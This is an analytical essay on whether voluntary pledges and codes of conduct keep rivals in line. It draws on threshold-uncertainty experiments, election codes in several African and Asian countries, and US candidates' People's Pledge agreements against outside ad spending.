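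Students in the treatments where pledges failed were about as trusting in general as the others. Between 21% and 27% in every treatment said they generally trusted others very much. But about half of those who knew the threshold strongly trusted the other players to honour their pledges, compared with about a tenth of those who did not know it. Most students who knew the threshold made pledges to announce what they would do or to build trust, while most of those who did not know it made pledges to get others to contribute.

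This fits the guilt explanation fairly well, since few people relied on the pledges and most players afterwards felt little or no betrayal. It fits less well with the idea that people care strongly about keeping their word. But breaking a pledge also saved more money when the threshold was unknown, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The students were not entirely selfish, either. Theory predicted no contributions under an unknown threshold, but more than a third of them gave up a little money for the group, contributing all ten of their cheap chips and none of the expensive ones.

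A code could recreate the known threshold by taking effect only if every rival signs and complies, so that its success depends on each one's restraint. But a single violation would then be enough to make the code fail. In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one student contributed far less than they had pledged, and all ten members lost €15.

### How much uncertainty is too much?

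The incentive to keep a pledge disappears abruptly as the threshold becomes less certain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg describe a dividing line for uncertainty, below which collective action should succeed and above which it should fail. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip repays its buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. The chip returns €1.55 if the range is 145 to 155, but only €0.80 if it is 140 to 160.

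The groups behaved much as this calculation suggests. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that 40% of groups in that experiment avoided catastrophe when the range was ten chips, but none did when it was 20 or wider. Better information about a danger may therefore not improve compliance until it is very precise.

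Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a version with ten rounds, in which players could see whether others were honouring their pledges. The 240 participants, students and staff at the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six. Each had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round. If the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. Players made pledges before the first round and again before the sixth.

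Groups contributed $119 on average when they knew the threshold and $101 when they did not. This 15% drop was smaller than the 49% drop in the one-round experiment, so repetition may have helped. The chance of avoiding catastrophe still fell from 90% to 42%, and pledges again exceeded contributions. Contributions held roughly steady over the rounds when the threshold was known but declined when it was uncertain, which suggests that they don't have to decline if everyone can see that their share is needed.

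Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their total contributions rose to an average of $124, and their chance of success was 61%. The improvement over 42% was not statistically significant, with only ten groups per treatment. If each member had contributed $22, the group would have reached $132 and been certain of success, but only a fifth of these groups contributed that much.

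In a later experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 adults online, aged 18 to 79, and put them in groups of five with 40 tokens each. When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, uncertainty about it did not significantly reduce contributions. The researchers think this was most likely because the range of possible thresholds was narrower than in the earlier ten-round experiments. When the threshold averaged 150 tokens, 64% of groups that knew it reached 150, compared with 28% of groups that did not know it.

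Even with a known threshold, more than a third of groups failed when the target was demanding. A simplified calculation shows why demanding codes need more trust, even among rivals who would all prefer to comply. To reach 150 tokens, each player had to give up 30 and keep 10. A player who gave nothing would make the group fail and would keep 4, while one who gave 30 in a group that failed would keep only 1. Giving is therefore worthwhile if the player sees at least a one-in-three chance that all four others will do their share. For the 100-token target, where success leaves each player with 20, a one-in-nine chance is enough.

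Hurlstone and colleagues also found that pledges made before the sixth round predicted a group's total contributions, while those made at the start did not. They conclude that countries should update their climate commitments when new information arrives. That may be good advice, but the finding only weakly supports it. The pledges covered all ten rounds, and players had already made half of their contributions before the second pledge, so it was partly a report of what they had done.

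### From students to organisations

The participants in these threshold experiments were individuals playing for small sums. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman 2014) mentions other experiments, resource games whose players make their living from real common resources. But even a fisher deciding for herself is quite different from a company with a board, lawyers and investors.

The results that depend on payoffs probably carry over best to companies. A company that would suffer from its own breach has a reason to comply even if nobody there would feel guilty. The same reasoning suggests that organisations will also defect in a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps more consistently than students do, because investors can replace a manager who keeps giving up profits to honour a pledge.

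Conscience probably matters less for companies than it did for the students. A student who dropped five expensive chips saved at most €5, and many people will pay that much to feel honest. A pledge of 15 chips was also unambiguous, whereas a company's lawyers can word a promise so loosely that the company never clearly breaks it. Staff turnover weakens personal attachment to the promise, since the executive who has to keep it may not have made it.

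Other features of the laboratory probably made promises look weaker than they would be among real rivals. The Magdeburg students knew each other only by letters and played for money once, so breaking a pledge could not damage anyone's reputation. Organisations sign codes under their own names and usually expect to meet again. They also employ people who may object or talk to a journalist if the organisation breaks its word. The laboratory percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how many signatories will comply. The gap between what people pledged and what they did when the threshold was uncertain is a more useful guide, because it appeared both in a single round among strangers and over ten rounds in which everyone could see who was falling short.

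## Have election codes of conduct changed how parties behave?

The stakes in an election are far higher than in the experiments, because a party that breaks its promise may win control of the police and the national budget for years. Nigeria and Kenya both adopted codes after elections in which more than 800 people died, and their next elections were much calmer, but it is harder to tell whether the codes were the reason.

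### Who writes a code, who signs it and who hears complaints

Election commissions often write the code themselves. For its 2011 election, Liberia's commission adapted a code from 2005 and consulted the parties on it once. In other countries the parties do most of the drafting. Monney and Valladares Molleda recommend this because they expect parties to take more responsibility for rules they wrote. They warn against standard templates and against leaving the text to outside experts, which used to be common. They also advise starting well before the campaign, while the parties can still talk calmly, but not so early that nobody sees the need for a code.

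Ghana's party leaders helped choose a consultant to draft their 2012 code, then debated the draft at a weekend retreat and made all the decisions themselves. They finished at least a year before the election. Georgia's parties began their 2016 code only after violence broke out in the run-up to that year's election. Parliament adopted it with 87 of 150 members in favour, but the opposition United National Movement refused to take part while the perpetrators of an attack in Kortskheli went unpunished. If a major party rejects a code, the code gives the other parties little reason to expect restraint from that party.

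Party leaders normally sign for their members and supporters, although Nigeria's 2015 accord covered only the presidential candidates. The parties may handle complaints themselves. In Myanmar in 2015, a committee of party delegates issued joint statements against practices such as tearing down posters. Joint statements keep the parties talking, but they name no culprit, so the culprit suffers little. Peru instead uses a Tribunal of Honour, made up of respected citizens from outside the parties, whom the parties choose by consensus. It cannot fine anyone, but in 2016 it publicly declared a presidential candidate unfit for office after journalists accused him of plagiarising parts of his doctoral thesis.

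An electoral commission can help even if it has no power to punish. Goodwin-Gill (1998), in *Codes of Conduct for Elections*, a study for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, observes that commissions have often prevented disputes simply by making the parties meet regularly. But he warns that somebody has to interpret the code and respond to breaches, because parties under pressure look for every possible advantage and even reasonable people can misread a rule.

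### Exposure without legal penalties

Ghana's parties adopted their first code in 2000, agreeing to protect the integrity of the vote and cooperate with electoral officers. They wrote new versions for the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections, and according to International IDEA, each time they tried to correct weaknesses in the previous version.

The 2008 code created an enforcement body in each of the country's ten regions and a national one in Accra. Each regional body brought together the parties with seats in parliament and the regional directors of the electoral and civic education commissions. It investigated breaches and reported them to the national body. Under the 2012 code, the regional bodies reported every month, and the national body publicly named parties that had broken the rules and could alert the security agencies to dangerous conduct. Party leaders held their own monthly meetings,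 where they rebuked colleagues for breaches.

Ransford Gyampo, the Ghanaian professor who wrote the case study in Monney and Valladares Molleda's guide, believes the codes helped keep the peace. He thinks the 2012 code did more than earlier ones and mentions its enforcement bodies, but the 2008 code had those too. His case study doesn't compare the number of violent incidents under the different codes. He concedes that parties sometimes ignored the rules because the code was not binding.

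Several other things could explain Ghana's relative calm. The monthly meetings began under a programme founded in 2003, five years before the enforcement bodies existed. The programme also provided some of the parties' funding, which gave them a financial reason to stay on good terms with the organisers. Ghana also had national, regional and district peace councils, which the UN Development Programme helped to found. *Electoral violence prevention* (Birch and Muchlinski, 2017) cites research that found these councils beneficial.

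By 2008, Ghana's parties had been promising for eight years to protect the integrity of elections, but an experiment that year suggests that party workers still cheated where no observers were present. Observers at randomly selected voter registration centres reduced irregularities there, but some of the irregularities moved to nearby centres without observers. Mysliwiec and Barnes (2025) report in *Evidence on Fostering Fair, Inclusive & Nonviolent Elections* that this pattern points to coordination among party agents.

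Nigeria's Abuja Accord was a much hastier agreement. Muhammadu Buhari had lost the presidential elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011, and more than 800 people died in protests after the 2011 defeat. Before the 2015 election, he declared that he would not accept another defeat. In January 2015 the candidates met in Abuja and promised to act to prevent violence, campaign on issues instead of religion or ethnicity, and respect the result.

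Buhari suspected that the accord was a trick to make him concede in advance. Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, visited him the night before the ceremony and argued that it would restrict President Goodluck Jonathan equally. Buhari arrived late the next day, and Jonathan appeared only after him. Each man seems to have wanted the other's promise before giving his own, as players in an assurance game would. A National Peace Committee of elder statesmen and religious and traditional leaders monitored the accord, and the two men renewed their pledge two days before the vote in March.

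Buhari won and Jonathan conceded, the first time a Nigerian opposition candidate had defeated a sitting president at the polls. The terrorist group Boko Haram killed 41 people at voting centres, but there was nothing like the violence of 2011. However, that violence had followed a defeat for Buhari. Because he won in 2015, nobody knows whether he would have kept his promise after a fourth defeat, or whether his supporters would have stayed calm if he had.

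Jonathan's concession is better evidence for the accord, since he was the one who had to give up power. But the case study in Monney and Valladares Molleda's guide offers two other explanations. Nigerians widely trusted the electoral commission's leadership, so most people accepted its results, and Jonathan seems to have quickly concluded that he no longer had enough support. The case study still says that such declarations can have a major impact. That judgement warrants some caution, because the Kofi Annan Foundation helped to arrange the accord and contributed to the guide's case studies.

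Nigerians have since used similar accords in state elections. *Electoral Violence Mitigation Toolkit* (Sharma, 2022) describes the accords for the 2020 governorship elections in Edo and Ondo, which were supported by the toolkit's publisher, the International Republican Institute. The electoral commission, which had legal authority but little influence over politicians, worked for the first time with the National Peace Committee, which had moral authority but no enforcement powers. Three major television channels broadcast the signing ceremonies live.

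A survey by a partner of the institute found that 79% of respondents in Ondo thought the election would have been violent without the committee, but only 48% knew that it had intervened. Unless the first question went only to people who had heard of the committee's work, at least 31% of respondents credited it with preventing violence without knowing that it had intervened. The survey is better evidence that the accords were popular than that they worked. In both states, nearly nine in ten respondents wanted the signings to continue.

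### Codes that a commission polices

India's Model Code of Conduct has no statutory force, but the election commission has sometimes policed it aggressively. During the 1996 parliamentary election, it sent teams with video cameras to record political meetings. Goodwin-Gill, relying on newspaper reports, describes a campaign with no wall paintings, banners, posters or loudspeakers, in which parties had to do far more door-to-door canvassing. It is hard to believe that a country of India's size had no posters at all, but the change must have been striking for newspapers to report it that way.

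The commission was also enforcing the election laws, so the change in parties' behavior can't all be attributed to the code. The commission also banned films starring actors with political connections and stopped cotton exports because it thought they might sway voters in cotton-growing regions. Critics thought this excessive. A powerful referee can extend a vague code to conduct that the signatories never expected it to cover.

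Posters are also unusually easy to police, because they stay up long enough for an official to film them. If party workers threaten a shopkeeper at night, the only evidence may be the word of a frightened witness. India's success with posters is therefore weak evidence that a similar effort would stop intimidation.

South Africa's code is legally binding, and every party must agree to it before taking part in an election. It requires parties to speak out against political violence, tell each other about planned events, and either accept the result or challenge it in court. According to the electoral commission, as reported in the South African newspaper The Citizen, a person who breaks the code can go to prison for up to ten years. A party can be fined, be banned from working in an area, or have its votes there cancelled.

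Cancelling votes takes away what a party won by intimidation, whereas a rich party might think a seat worth the fine. But cancellation also discards the ballots of people who did nothing wrong, which could make the authorities reluctant to use it. Having severe penalties doesn't show that parties behave well, because the penalties deter only parties that expect the authorities to impose them.

Pakistan's parties seem to have had no such expectation in 2013. The country's election commission had written a code for parties and candidates, and the Free and Fair Election Network, a Pakistani group of election observers, checked 49 rallies against it. According to *Flouting the rules* (2013), an editorial in The Express Tribune, 86% of the rallies, or about 42, broke the code. The offenders included the Pakistan Peoples Party, the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz and Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf. The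 commission had received more than 700 complaints, and the authorities were still investigating them about two weeks before the vote.

A single percentage doesn't measure how serious the breaches were, and the observers may have chosen rallies where they expected trouble. But clearly many parties broke the rules, so a party that kept them would have been complying almost alone. Outsiders found the breaches fairly easily, so the problem was probably a lack of prompt penalties more than a lack of monitoring.

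The same was true of some breaches in Nepal in 2019, before by-elections for 52 vacant posts. About a month before the vote, the election commission issued a code that barred party leaders from travelling by helicopter to campaign. Senior members of the governing Nepal Communist Party and the opposition Nepali Congress flew anyway, according to The Kathmandu Post's *There is a blatant disregard for the Election Code of Conduct*. Candidates also campaigned in schools. Helicopter flights are easy to see, but it is harder to find out who paid for them. The commission relied on complaints, press reports and its own limited checks, and the newspaper called for it to have legal powers to investigate campaign spending with the central bank and the tax authorities.

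The commission was in a much stronger position in 2008, when Nepal elected an assembly to write a new constitution after its civil war. That code was legally binding, and the commission could impose a fine, bar a candidate for six years or annul a winning candidacy. According to Bhojraj Pokharel, who headed the commission at the time, most parties respected the code and all of them accepted the results. But he also reports that many people, including candidates, were killed, injured or kidnapped during the election. The authorities postponed or cancelled voting at 106 polling stations, partly because of violence.

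According to Pokharel, police and election staff also sometimes held back from enforcing the rules because they worried that it would hurt their careers, since an opposition party was gaining influence and might soon be in power. Legal penalties depend on officials being willing to impose them, and in a close election those officials may soon have to work under the party they punish.

### What comparisons across countries can tell

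Most elections pass without widespread killing, whether or not the parties have a code. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, only about 10% involve violence on that scale, according to an interview published by the U.S. Institute of Peace. Violence of some kind is much more common. Freedom House estimated that it affected 40% of national elections in 2024, according to Mysliwiec and Barnes. A peaceful vote after parties sign a code is therefore rather weak evidence that signing it helped.

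Countries also tend to adopt codes after their worst elections. Suppose a country has a violent election one time in four, purely by chance. If it adopts a useless code after each violent election, the next one will still be peaceful three times in four, and the code will appear to have worked. Kenya adopted its code after the 2007 election, when more than 1,000 people died, but its 2002 election had been peaceful. By the next election, in 2013, it also had a new constitution, reformed courts and new election laws, so it is almost impossible to say what the code contributed.

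Birch and Muchlinski made the most ambitious attempt to look beyond individual cases, examining about 670 national elections from 2003 to 2015. The UN Development Programme provided electoral assistance in 99 of them. In 46 of these, it trained election officials, police or others. In 26, it tried to change attitudes to violence through codes, peace pledges, mediation, dialogue or public messages. They compared levels of violence using two independent datasets, one of expert ratings and one of incidents in the news, and adjusted for other likely causes such as fraud, corruption and ethnic exclusion.

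Elections with attitude-changing programmes had less violence by governments and their allies. This violence was 0.86 points lower on a four-point scale, with about 0.7 fewer attacks over ten months. Elections with training had about 1.3 fewer attacks by opposition supporters and others outside the state, although this was clear only in the incident data. The same data also provided weak evidence that attitude-changing programmes slightly increased violence by people outside the state.

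The study doesn't show what codes achieve, because it combines them with four or five other activities. It may also have misclassified some elections that had codes, since it recorded only the UN agency's work and would have counted a code written without the agency's help as no programme. Selection is another problem. The study adjusted for the agency's tendency to work in countries with weak electoral authorities, but a government that agrees to talks with its opponents may already intend to use less force than one that refuses.

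Research on alternatives to codes is more encouraging. *Preventing Election Violence*, by Claes, Macdonald and colleagues, compared elections in Bangladesh, Honduras, Malawi, Moldova and Thailand, where the risk of violence was roughly equal beforehand. It concluded that well-run security forces and election administration had the most promise, while the measurable effects of peace messages and youth programmes were small or unclear. In a survey that Sharma cites, experts ranked reform of the election commission first and voluntary codes last among ten ways to prevent electoral malpractice. The question concerned malpractice in general, though, and codes might do better against violence.

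No study appears to have isolated the effect of an election code or peace pledge. Sharma wrote in 2022 that nobody had systematically evaluated codes, and in October 2025 Mysliwiec and Barnes were still calling for experiments on what changes politicians' incentives to use violence. Finding similar elections to compare is also difficult, since *Explaining election violence* (2025), a review of 65 quantitative articles, found no consistent set of factors that predicts which elections turn violent.

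At least four Nigerian states signed local versions of the Abuja Accord in 2015, and researchers could run a better test by comparing violence there with violence in similar states that did not sign. The test would be stronger still if the organisers of a future accord chose the first states at random. An experiment during Nigeria's 2007 election showed that randomised research on electoral violence is feasible. According to Birch and Muchlinski's summary, community campaigns with town meetings and street theatre made voters less tolerant of violence and more able to resist intimidation. But that experiment targeted voters, so it provides little evidence of how party leaders respond to their own promises.

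### Free agreement and the power to punish

People who design codes often argue that they work best when parties agree to them freely and a commission can punish breaches. The cases test this only roughly, because they also differ in many other ways.

| Code | Who wrote it | Who policed it | What observers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ghana, 2012** | Parties, with a consultant | Bodies that could name offenders | Contributed to peace, with some rules ignored |
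| **Nigeria, 2015** | Candidates' advisers and mediators | Committee of respected citizens | Isolated violence and a peaceful transfer of power |
| **Kenya, 2013** | Parliament, after wide consultation | Commission that could fine parties | No major outbreak, but chaotic party primaries |
| **Nepal, 2008** | Commission, with the parties' signed agreement | Commission that could fine and disqualify | General compliance, but also killings and kidnappings |
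| **Pakistan, 2013** | Commission | Commission | Breaches at most of the rallies observed |

Nepal in 2008 came closest to meeting both conditions. The commission held several rounds of talks, and party representatives signed minutes recording each point they agreed on. The violence was still worse than in Ghana or Kenya, which had weaker penalties, but Nepal had only just ended a civil war, and the violence might have been much worse without a code. Pakistan's experience suggests that a code imposed from above can fail badly, but it doesn't show that the parties would have behaved better if they had written the rules themselves.

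The two conditions can also work against each other. Myanmar's parties worried that the commission would later turn their voluntary promises into legal restrictions, and they would not continue without guarantees. A careful party will promise less if breaking any promise could later become an offence. Peru avoided this problem by starting with a voluntary commitment. In 2005 the parties agreed to publish their candidates' backgrounds and their policy programmes, and Congress made this a legal duty only after they had tried it.

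Monney and Valladares Molleda argue that public exposure can deter violations better than legal penalties in countries where investigators are weak or courts are slow. In Malawi in 2014, a committee of religious leaders led the presidential candidates in signing a peace declaration. Sharma reports that politicians feared losing legitimacy with their voters if they appeared to defy the committee. A party with many churchgoing supporters may well fear a bishop's criticism more than a fine imposed two years later.

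Who controls the punishment matters a great deal. Birch and Muchlinski note that governments and their allies commit most electoral violence, and a commission that answers to the government is unlikely to punish them. Outside force has a similar limitation. *Protecting the vote*, a study of UN peacekeeping in Africa, found less electoral violence where peacekeepers were present, but the difference was smaller for violence by people linked to the government. Giving the governing party the power to punish could even make a code worse, since the party could use that power against the opposition.

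Voluntary agreement and legal penalties are therefore probably less important than a referee who doesn't depend on the winner. An independent commission might also keep the peace without any code, by running an election that the losers believe they lost. Birch and Muchlinski explain the benefits of training this way, and the same explanation would account for much of what happened in Nigeria in 2015.

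### When leaders cannot control their followers

A party leader may sign a code sincerely and still fail to deliver what it promises. In *Election violence prevention during democratic transitions*, a study based on a field experiment in Liberia, Pruett (2024) points out that police and party youth wings carry out election violence alongside their ordinary work. They have to act fast when a ballot box goes missing or a crowd loses patience, and no party leader is there to consult. The police are a further problem because nobody who signs a code among parties speaks for them.

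Local candidates also have different incentives from their leaders. Suppose a candidate in a close race can raise his chance of winning from 50% to 60% by sending young men to frighten his rival's supporters. His party gains a tenth of a seat on average. If the resulting scandal lowers the party's chances by one percentage point in each of 40 other close races, it loses four tenths of a seat. The leader would like him to stop, but the candidate cares mainly about his own race.

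The leader can threaten to drop him, but may not want to carry out the threat. Once the violence has happened, the candidate has a 60% chance of winning. If the party dropped him without a replacement, it would lose 0.6 of a seat and save at most 0.4. A candidate who works this out can ignore the threat. If there is still time to nominate somebody else with a 45% chance, the party loses only 0.15 of a seat by dropping him, and the threat becomes believable. The Kenyan case study in Monney and Valladares Molleda's guide has a similar lesson from 2013, which is that the commission has to make parties keep to the election timetable so that it can settle disputes before it prints the ballot papers.

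Drafters and organisers of codes have tried to close the gap between leaders and followers in several ways. Kenya's code required parties to take reasonable steps to discipline their members. The organisers of the Abuja Accord had the ceremony broadcast live so that local candidates and activists would see their leaders renounce violence. Monney and Valladares Molleda add that leaders often don't know about breaches, and that telling them can be enough. The gap is hardest to close in remote places. Myanmar's parties wanted to extend their monitoring to more than 300 localities but made little progress, and the central committee arranged visits to only six of the country's 15 states and regions.

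When a party's supporters break the code locally, rival parties struggle to tell whether its leader was responsible. A leader who ordered an attack will claim that he couldn't control his supporters, and so will a leader who really couldn't. The leader's actions afterward are better evidence than his claim. An honest leader can name the offender, help the police and drop the candidate while there is still time, all of which would harm the interests of a leader who wanted the violence.

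### The last days before the vote

All these controls get weaker as polling day approaches. A public rebuke hurts a party by losing it votes, so one that comes after the polls close does no harm until the next election. Late in the campaign, parties also know which seats are close, and frightening a few hundred voters may be enough to decide one. If a commission takes three weeks to rule on a complaint, only penalties that apply after the election can deter violations in the last three weeks of the campaign. Annulling a victory, as Nepal's commission could do in 2008, is one of the few penalties that remain effective until polling day.

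Parties can evade closer monitoring on polling day by cheating earlier. Mysliwiec and Barnes cite evidence that parties respond to election observers by moving irregularities to voter registration, and field experiments in Azerbaijan, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan suggested that autocrats may turn from fraud to vote buying and intimidation. Serious violence can also come after polling day. Kenya's legally binding code ran from the dissolution of parliament on 14 January 2013 until polling day on 4 March, even though the violence that led Kenyans to write it had broken out after the polls closed at an earlier election.

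## Do campaign pledges hold better when they name a referee or a penalty?

Most election codes leave the penalty for a breach to a commission or to the voters. Scott Brown, the Republican senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, set their own penalty in the People's Pledge, which they signed in January 2012 to keep outside groups from advertising in their US Senate race. The Supreme Court had ruled in Citizens United v. FEC in 2010 that the government could not restrict independent election spending by corporations. By 2012, super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate, were spending heavily in close contests.

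Neither candidate could order such a group to stop, so each agreed to pay a penalty if a group's ads helped them. Under the text published by Blue Mass Group (2012), a political blog, a candidate who benefited from a group's ads, whether for them or against their opponent, had to give half the cost of the ads to a charity of the opponent's choice. The candidate had to pay within three days of finding out who had bought the ads and for how much. The clause covered television, radio and online ads, including those bought by the candidates' own national and state parties.

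### Two cheques

Brown paid twice in March 2012, first after the Coalition of Americans for Political Equality, a small organisation, ran online ads for him, and then after the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry lobby, ran ads supporting his position on oil taxes. Bierman (2012), in *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds*, reports that Brown agreed to send the Autism Consortium cheques for $1,000 and $34,545. Sitaraman (2014), in *Contracting Around Citizens United*, puts the first penalty at $327, so Brown may have paid more than he owed.

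Brown's campaign argued that the pledge didn't cover the oil ads because they were about issues, although the text includes any ad that "promotes or supports" an identified candidate. Warren's campaign publicly demanded the money. Within days Brown agreed to pay and said he would treat issue ads as covered from then on. According to Sitaraman, who was Warren's policy director when the campaigns drafted the pledge, no other outside group bought covered ads before election day.

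Outside groups accounted for 9% of all spending in the Massachusetts race, compared with 47% in Ohio's Senate race that year, 62% in Virginia's and 64% in Wisconsin's. These figures come from Common Cause, which campaigned for such pledges. Its paper *A Plea for A Pledge* also reports that 36% of television ads in Massachusetts were negative, compared with an average of 84% in the other three states.

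Outside groups accounted for only 9% of the spending partly because the candidates raised so much. Brown and Warren spent about $77 million in the most expensive Senate race of the year, while outside groups spent about $8 million. If the candidates had spent half as much, the same $8 million would have been 17% of the total.

Comparing ad spending before and after the signing gives stronger evidence. Party officials told Bierman that before the signing, outside groups had spent about $3 million on ads against Brown and more than $1.6 million on ads against Warren. Judging by the penalties, the ads that broke the pledge in the next nine months cost about $70,000.

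Some of the money probably moved to phone calls and mail, which the pledge didn't cover. Crossroads GPS, a group linked to the Republican strategist Karl Rove, paid for recorded calls against Warren. The Patriot Post (2013), in a hostile opinion column, cites a Boston Globe report of a "blizzard of attack mailings" that outsiders had funded. If party officials' figures for the early ads are right, outsiders spent roughly $3 million or more on things the pledge left out.

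### Why groups that had signed nothing stayed out

The US Chamber of Commerce and Rove's groups never promised to respect the pledge. Brown and Warren wrote jointly to outside groups that they should respect it anyway because "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help." They also asked television and radio stations to refuse the groups' ads.

The damage was smaller than the letter implied. Suppose a group spends $1 million on ads for a candidate, who then pays $500,000 to charity. Sitaraman points out that the candidate's side still ends up with $500,000 of extra advertising. On these figures alone, the group should stay out only if its ads do less than half as much good per dollar as the candidate's own. The group's ads may well be less effective, because it cannot coordinate with the campaign and so doesn't know its strategy. The ads would also set off several days of news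 stories about whether the candidate would pay, and that was probably a large part of the deterrent.

A penalty equal to the full cost of the ads would deter more groups, but it would also make it easier for a reckless group to bankrupt a candidate. Even at 50%, a candidate with $5 million could not pay the $6 million penalty for a $12 million advertising campaign, and voters might well excuse a refusal. The pledge was therefore weakest against the biggest spenders. Brown's two cheques came to $35,545, and he had started the race in 2011 with about $10 million, so his payments don't show whether he would have paid a penalty large enough to strain his campaign.

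An enemy could also exploit the clause. Sitaraman imagines a group called "Businessmen Supporting Scott Brown" that thanks him on television for voting against equal pay legislation. Brown would owe the penalty because the ad looks friendly, even though it would lose him votes in Massachusetts. Bierman reports that a Democratic group in Missouri did something similar that year, running an ad that seemed to favour the Republican Todd Akin, whom many Democrats thought easier to beat. The Massachusetts pledge committed both campaigns to work together against "sham ads" but didn't say who would decide whether an ad was a sham.

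A court was unlikely to enforce the payment either. A lawsuit would probably have outlasted the campaign, and the winner would have had little reason to sue. Paying the penalty was therefore as voluntary as keeping the pledge, and Brown could have broken the pledge and then refused to pay.

The penalty still made a breach much easier to judge. People can argue for weeks about whether a candidate did enough to discourage his supporters, but it is simple to establish whether he sent a cheque within the three days the pledge allowed. Television stations also keep public records of who buys political ads and what they pay, so reporters could work out how much a candidate owed. Paying could even be good publicity. In March 2012 Brown ran a radio ad taking credit for the pledge.

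### A named referee, and pacts with weaker terms

Three Democrats running for governor of Rhode Island, Gina Raimondo, Angel Taveras and Clay Pell, signed a similar pledge in April 2014. They also had a referee, Common Cause's Rhode Island branch, which monitored and enforced the agreement, according to HuffPost. The table compares their pledge with three others.

| Pact | Promise | Who could rule on a breach | Cost of a breach | What happened |
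|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kerry and Weld, Massachusetts, 1996** | Spend no more than $6.9 million each | No enforcement mechanism | None set | Collapsed weeks before the vote |
| **Brown and Warren, Massachusetts, 2012** | Pay if outsiders advertise on your side | The candidates, watched by the press | Half the cost of the ads | Two payments, then no more covered ads |
| **Rhode Island Democrats, 2014** | Pay if outsiders advertise on your side | Common Cause Rhode Island | Half or all of the cost | One known breach, which two candidates agreed to pay for |
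| **European parties, 2024** | Label AI-generated material, among other commitments | Nobody who could impose a penalty | Bad publicity | One signatory labelled one AI image among dozens, some perhaps older than the code |

The breach in Rhode Island was a $1,200 ad against Taveras that a police union paid for in the Providence Journal. In *Rolling Back the Tide*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Crowther (2014) says that Raimondo and Pell both agreed to donate. Crowther says the penalty was half the cost of an ad, but the Associated Press (2014) reported that it was the full cost, split if two candidates benefited.

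Groups in Rhode Island spent far more on things the pledge allowed, which a referee faithfully applying its text could not stop. A super PAC supporting Raimondo spent $75,000 on direct mail, and a public employees' union spent $100,000 on a video that it posted on YouTube without paid promotion. Together they spent almost 150 times the cost of the police union's ad, but this was only about 1.5% of the $12 million spent on the race.

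The Rhode Island pledge held with a referee and the Brown-Warren pledge held without one, so these two races provide no evidence that naming a referee made the difference. The Rhode Island referee had only one small breach to handle, which nobody contested. A referee would have been more useful in the quarrel over the oil ads, which ended quickly only because Brown gave way.

The collapse of the 1996 pact between Senator John Kerry and Governor William Weld is limited evidence for penalties, because the pact had none but might have collapsed even with one. Kerry and Weld capped their own spending, with no more than $5 million of it for ads, and counted outside groups' spending against the limits. By late October each was accusing the other of cheating. Their promise was harder to keep than Brown and Warren's, since a spending cap stops a candidate from using his own money in the final weeks,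 when he most wants to, while Brown and Warren could spend everything they raised.

The European parties' 2024 code had a different weakness, because a missing label is much harder to notice than a television ad. AI Forensics found 51 unlabelled images in French campaigns. Although these came from parties outside the code, they suggest a fine would have achieved little unless someone was also looking for missing labels.

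Some penalties are also too weak to matter. In 2013, five Democrats signed a pledge in a Massachusetts congressional primary where it was hard to tell who gained from an attack on a rival. If a group that ran an attack ad had endorsed a candidate, that candidate had to pay. If it hadn't endorsed anyone, the candidates who benefited only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours. Sitaraman thinks this rule gave outside groups every incentive to attack without endorsing anyone, but he still calls the arrangement perhaps the most workable second-best option for a primary.

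### Why most candidates refused

Public Citizen and Common Cause wrote to candidates in more than 100 contested races in 2014. Candidates proposed the pledge in 18 races that year, up from two in 2012, according to Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014). Many of their opponents turned it down. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) reports that, as often as not, calls for a pledge seemed to be a way of attacking an opponent. Proposing a pledge can make a candidate look principled even, and perhaps especially, when the opponent refuses.

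For both sides to want to sign, Sitaraman argues, each must have enough money to reach voters without help and must fear that outside groups will help the other side more. A candidate who clearly expects to gain from outside money should refuse. The 2012 Massachusetts Senate race met both conditions. Brown and Warren were among the country's best-funded candidates. Outside groups had spent almost twice as much against Brown as against Warren, which gave him a reason to sign. But Warren had reason to worry too, because a Democratic official told Bierman that pro-Republican groups were spending about three times as much as pro-Democratic ones on Senate races nationally.

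Brown's later behaviour fits this explanation. When he prepared to run for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, he opposed a pledge there, though he was still praising his Massachusetts one the month before (HuffPost, *Scott Brown Touted His 'People's Pledge'*).

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has changed his position on outside spending more than once. In 2013 he signed a pledge with his primary opponent and, after winning the nomination, immediately called on the Republican Gabriel Gomez to sign one. Gomez refused, GBH (2013) reported. By 2019 Markey was the incumbent. Two challengers signed a pledge without him, and he proposed letting outside groups pay for positive ads, which Blue Mass Group (2019) called a loophole. He later lobbied the Democratic Party to ban super PACs from its primaries. When the Washington Examiner published *A Democratic senator wanted to ban super PACs in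 primaries*, Markey had so far declined to denounce a super PAC's ads attacking his opponent in his 2026 primary.

Other candidates refuse because they don't want to comply alone. In a Democratic primary in Maine, Troy Jackson, a former president of the state senate, would not abide by a pledge against outside money unless his rivals signed it too, the Sun Journal reports. The American Prospect (2026) describes an open letter in which donors urged Democratic candidates to take the People's Pledge and hinted that they might stop giving to those who didn't.

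### Do penalties cause compliance?

Public Citizen says the pledge has an "almost perfect track record" when candidates sign it jointly. That record excludes every race in which a candidate refused to sign, where heavy outside spending was most likely. Candidates who accept a penalty may also be the ones who never expected to pay it.

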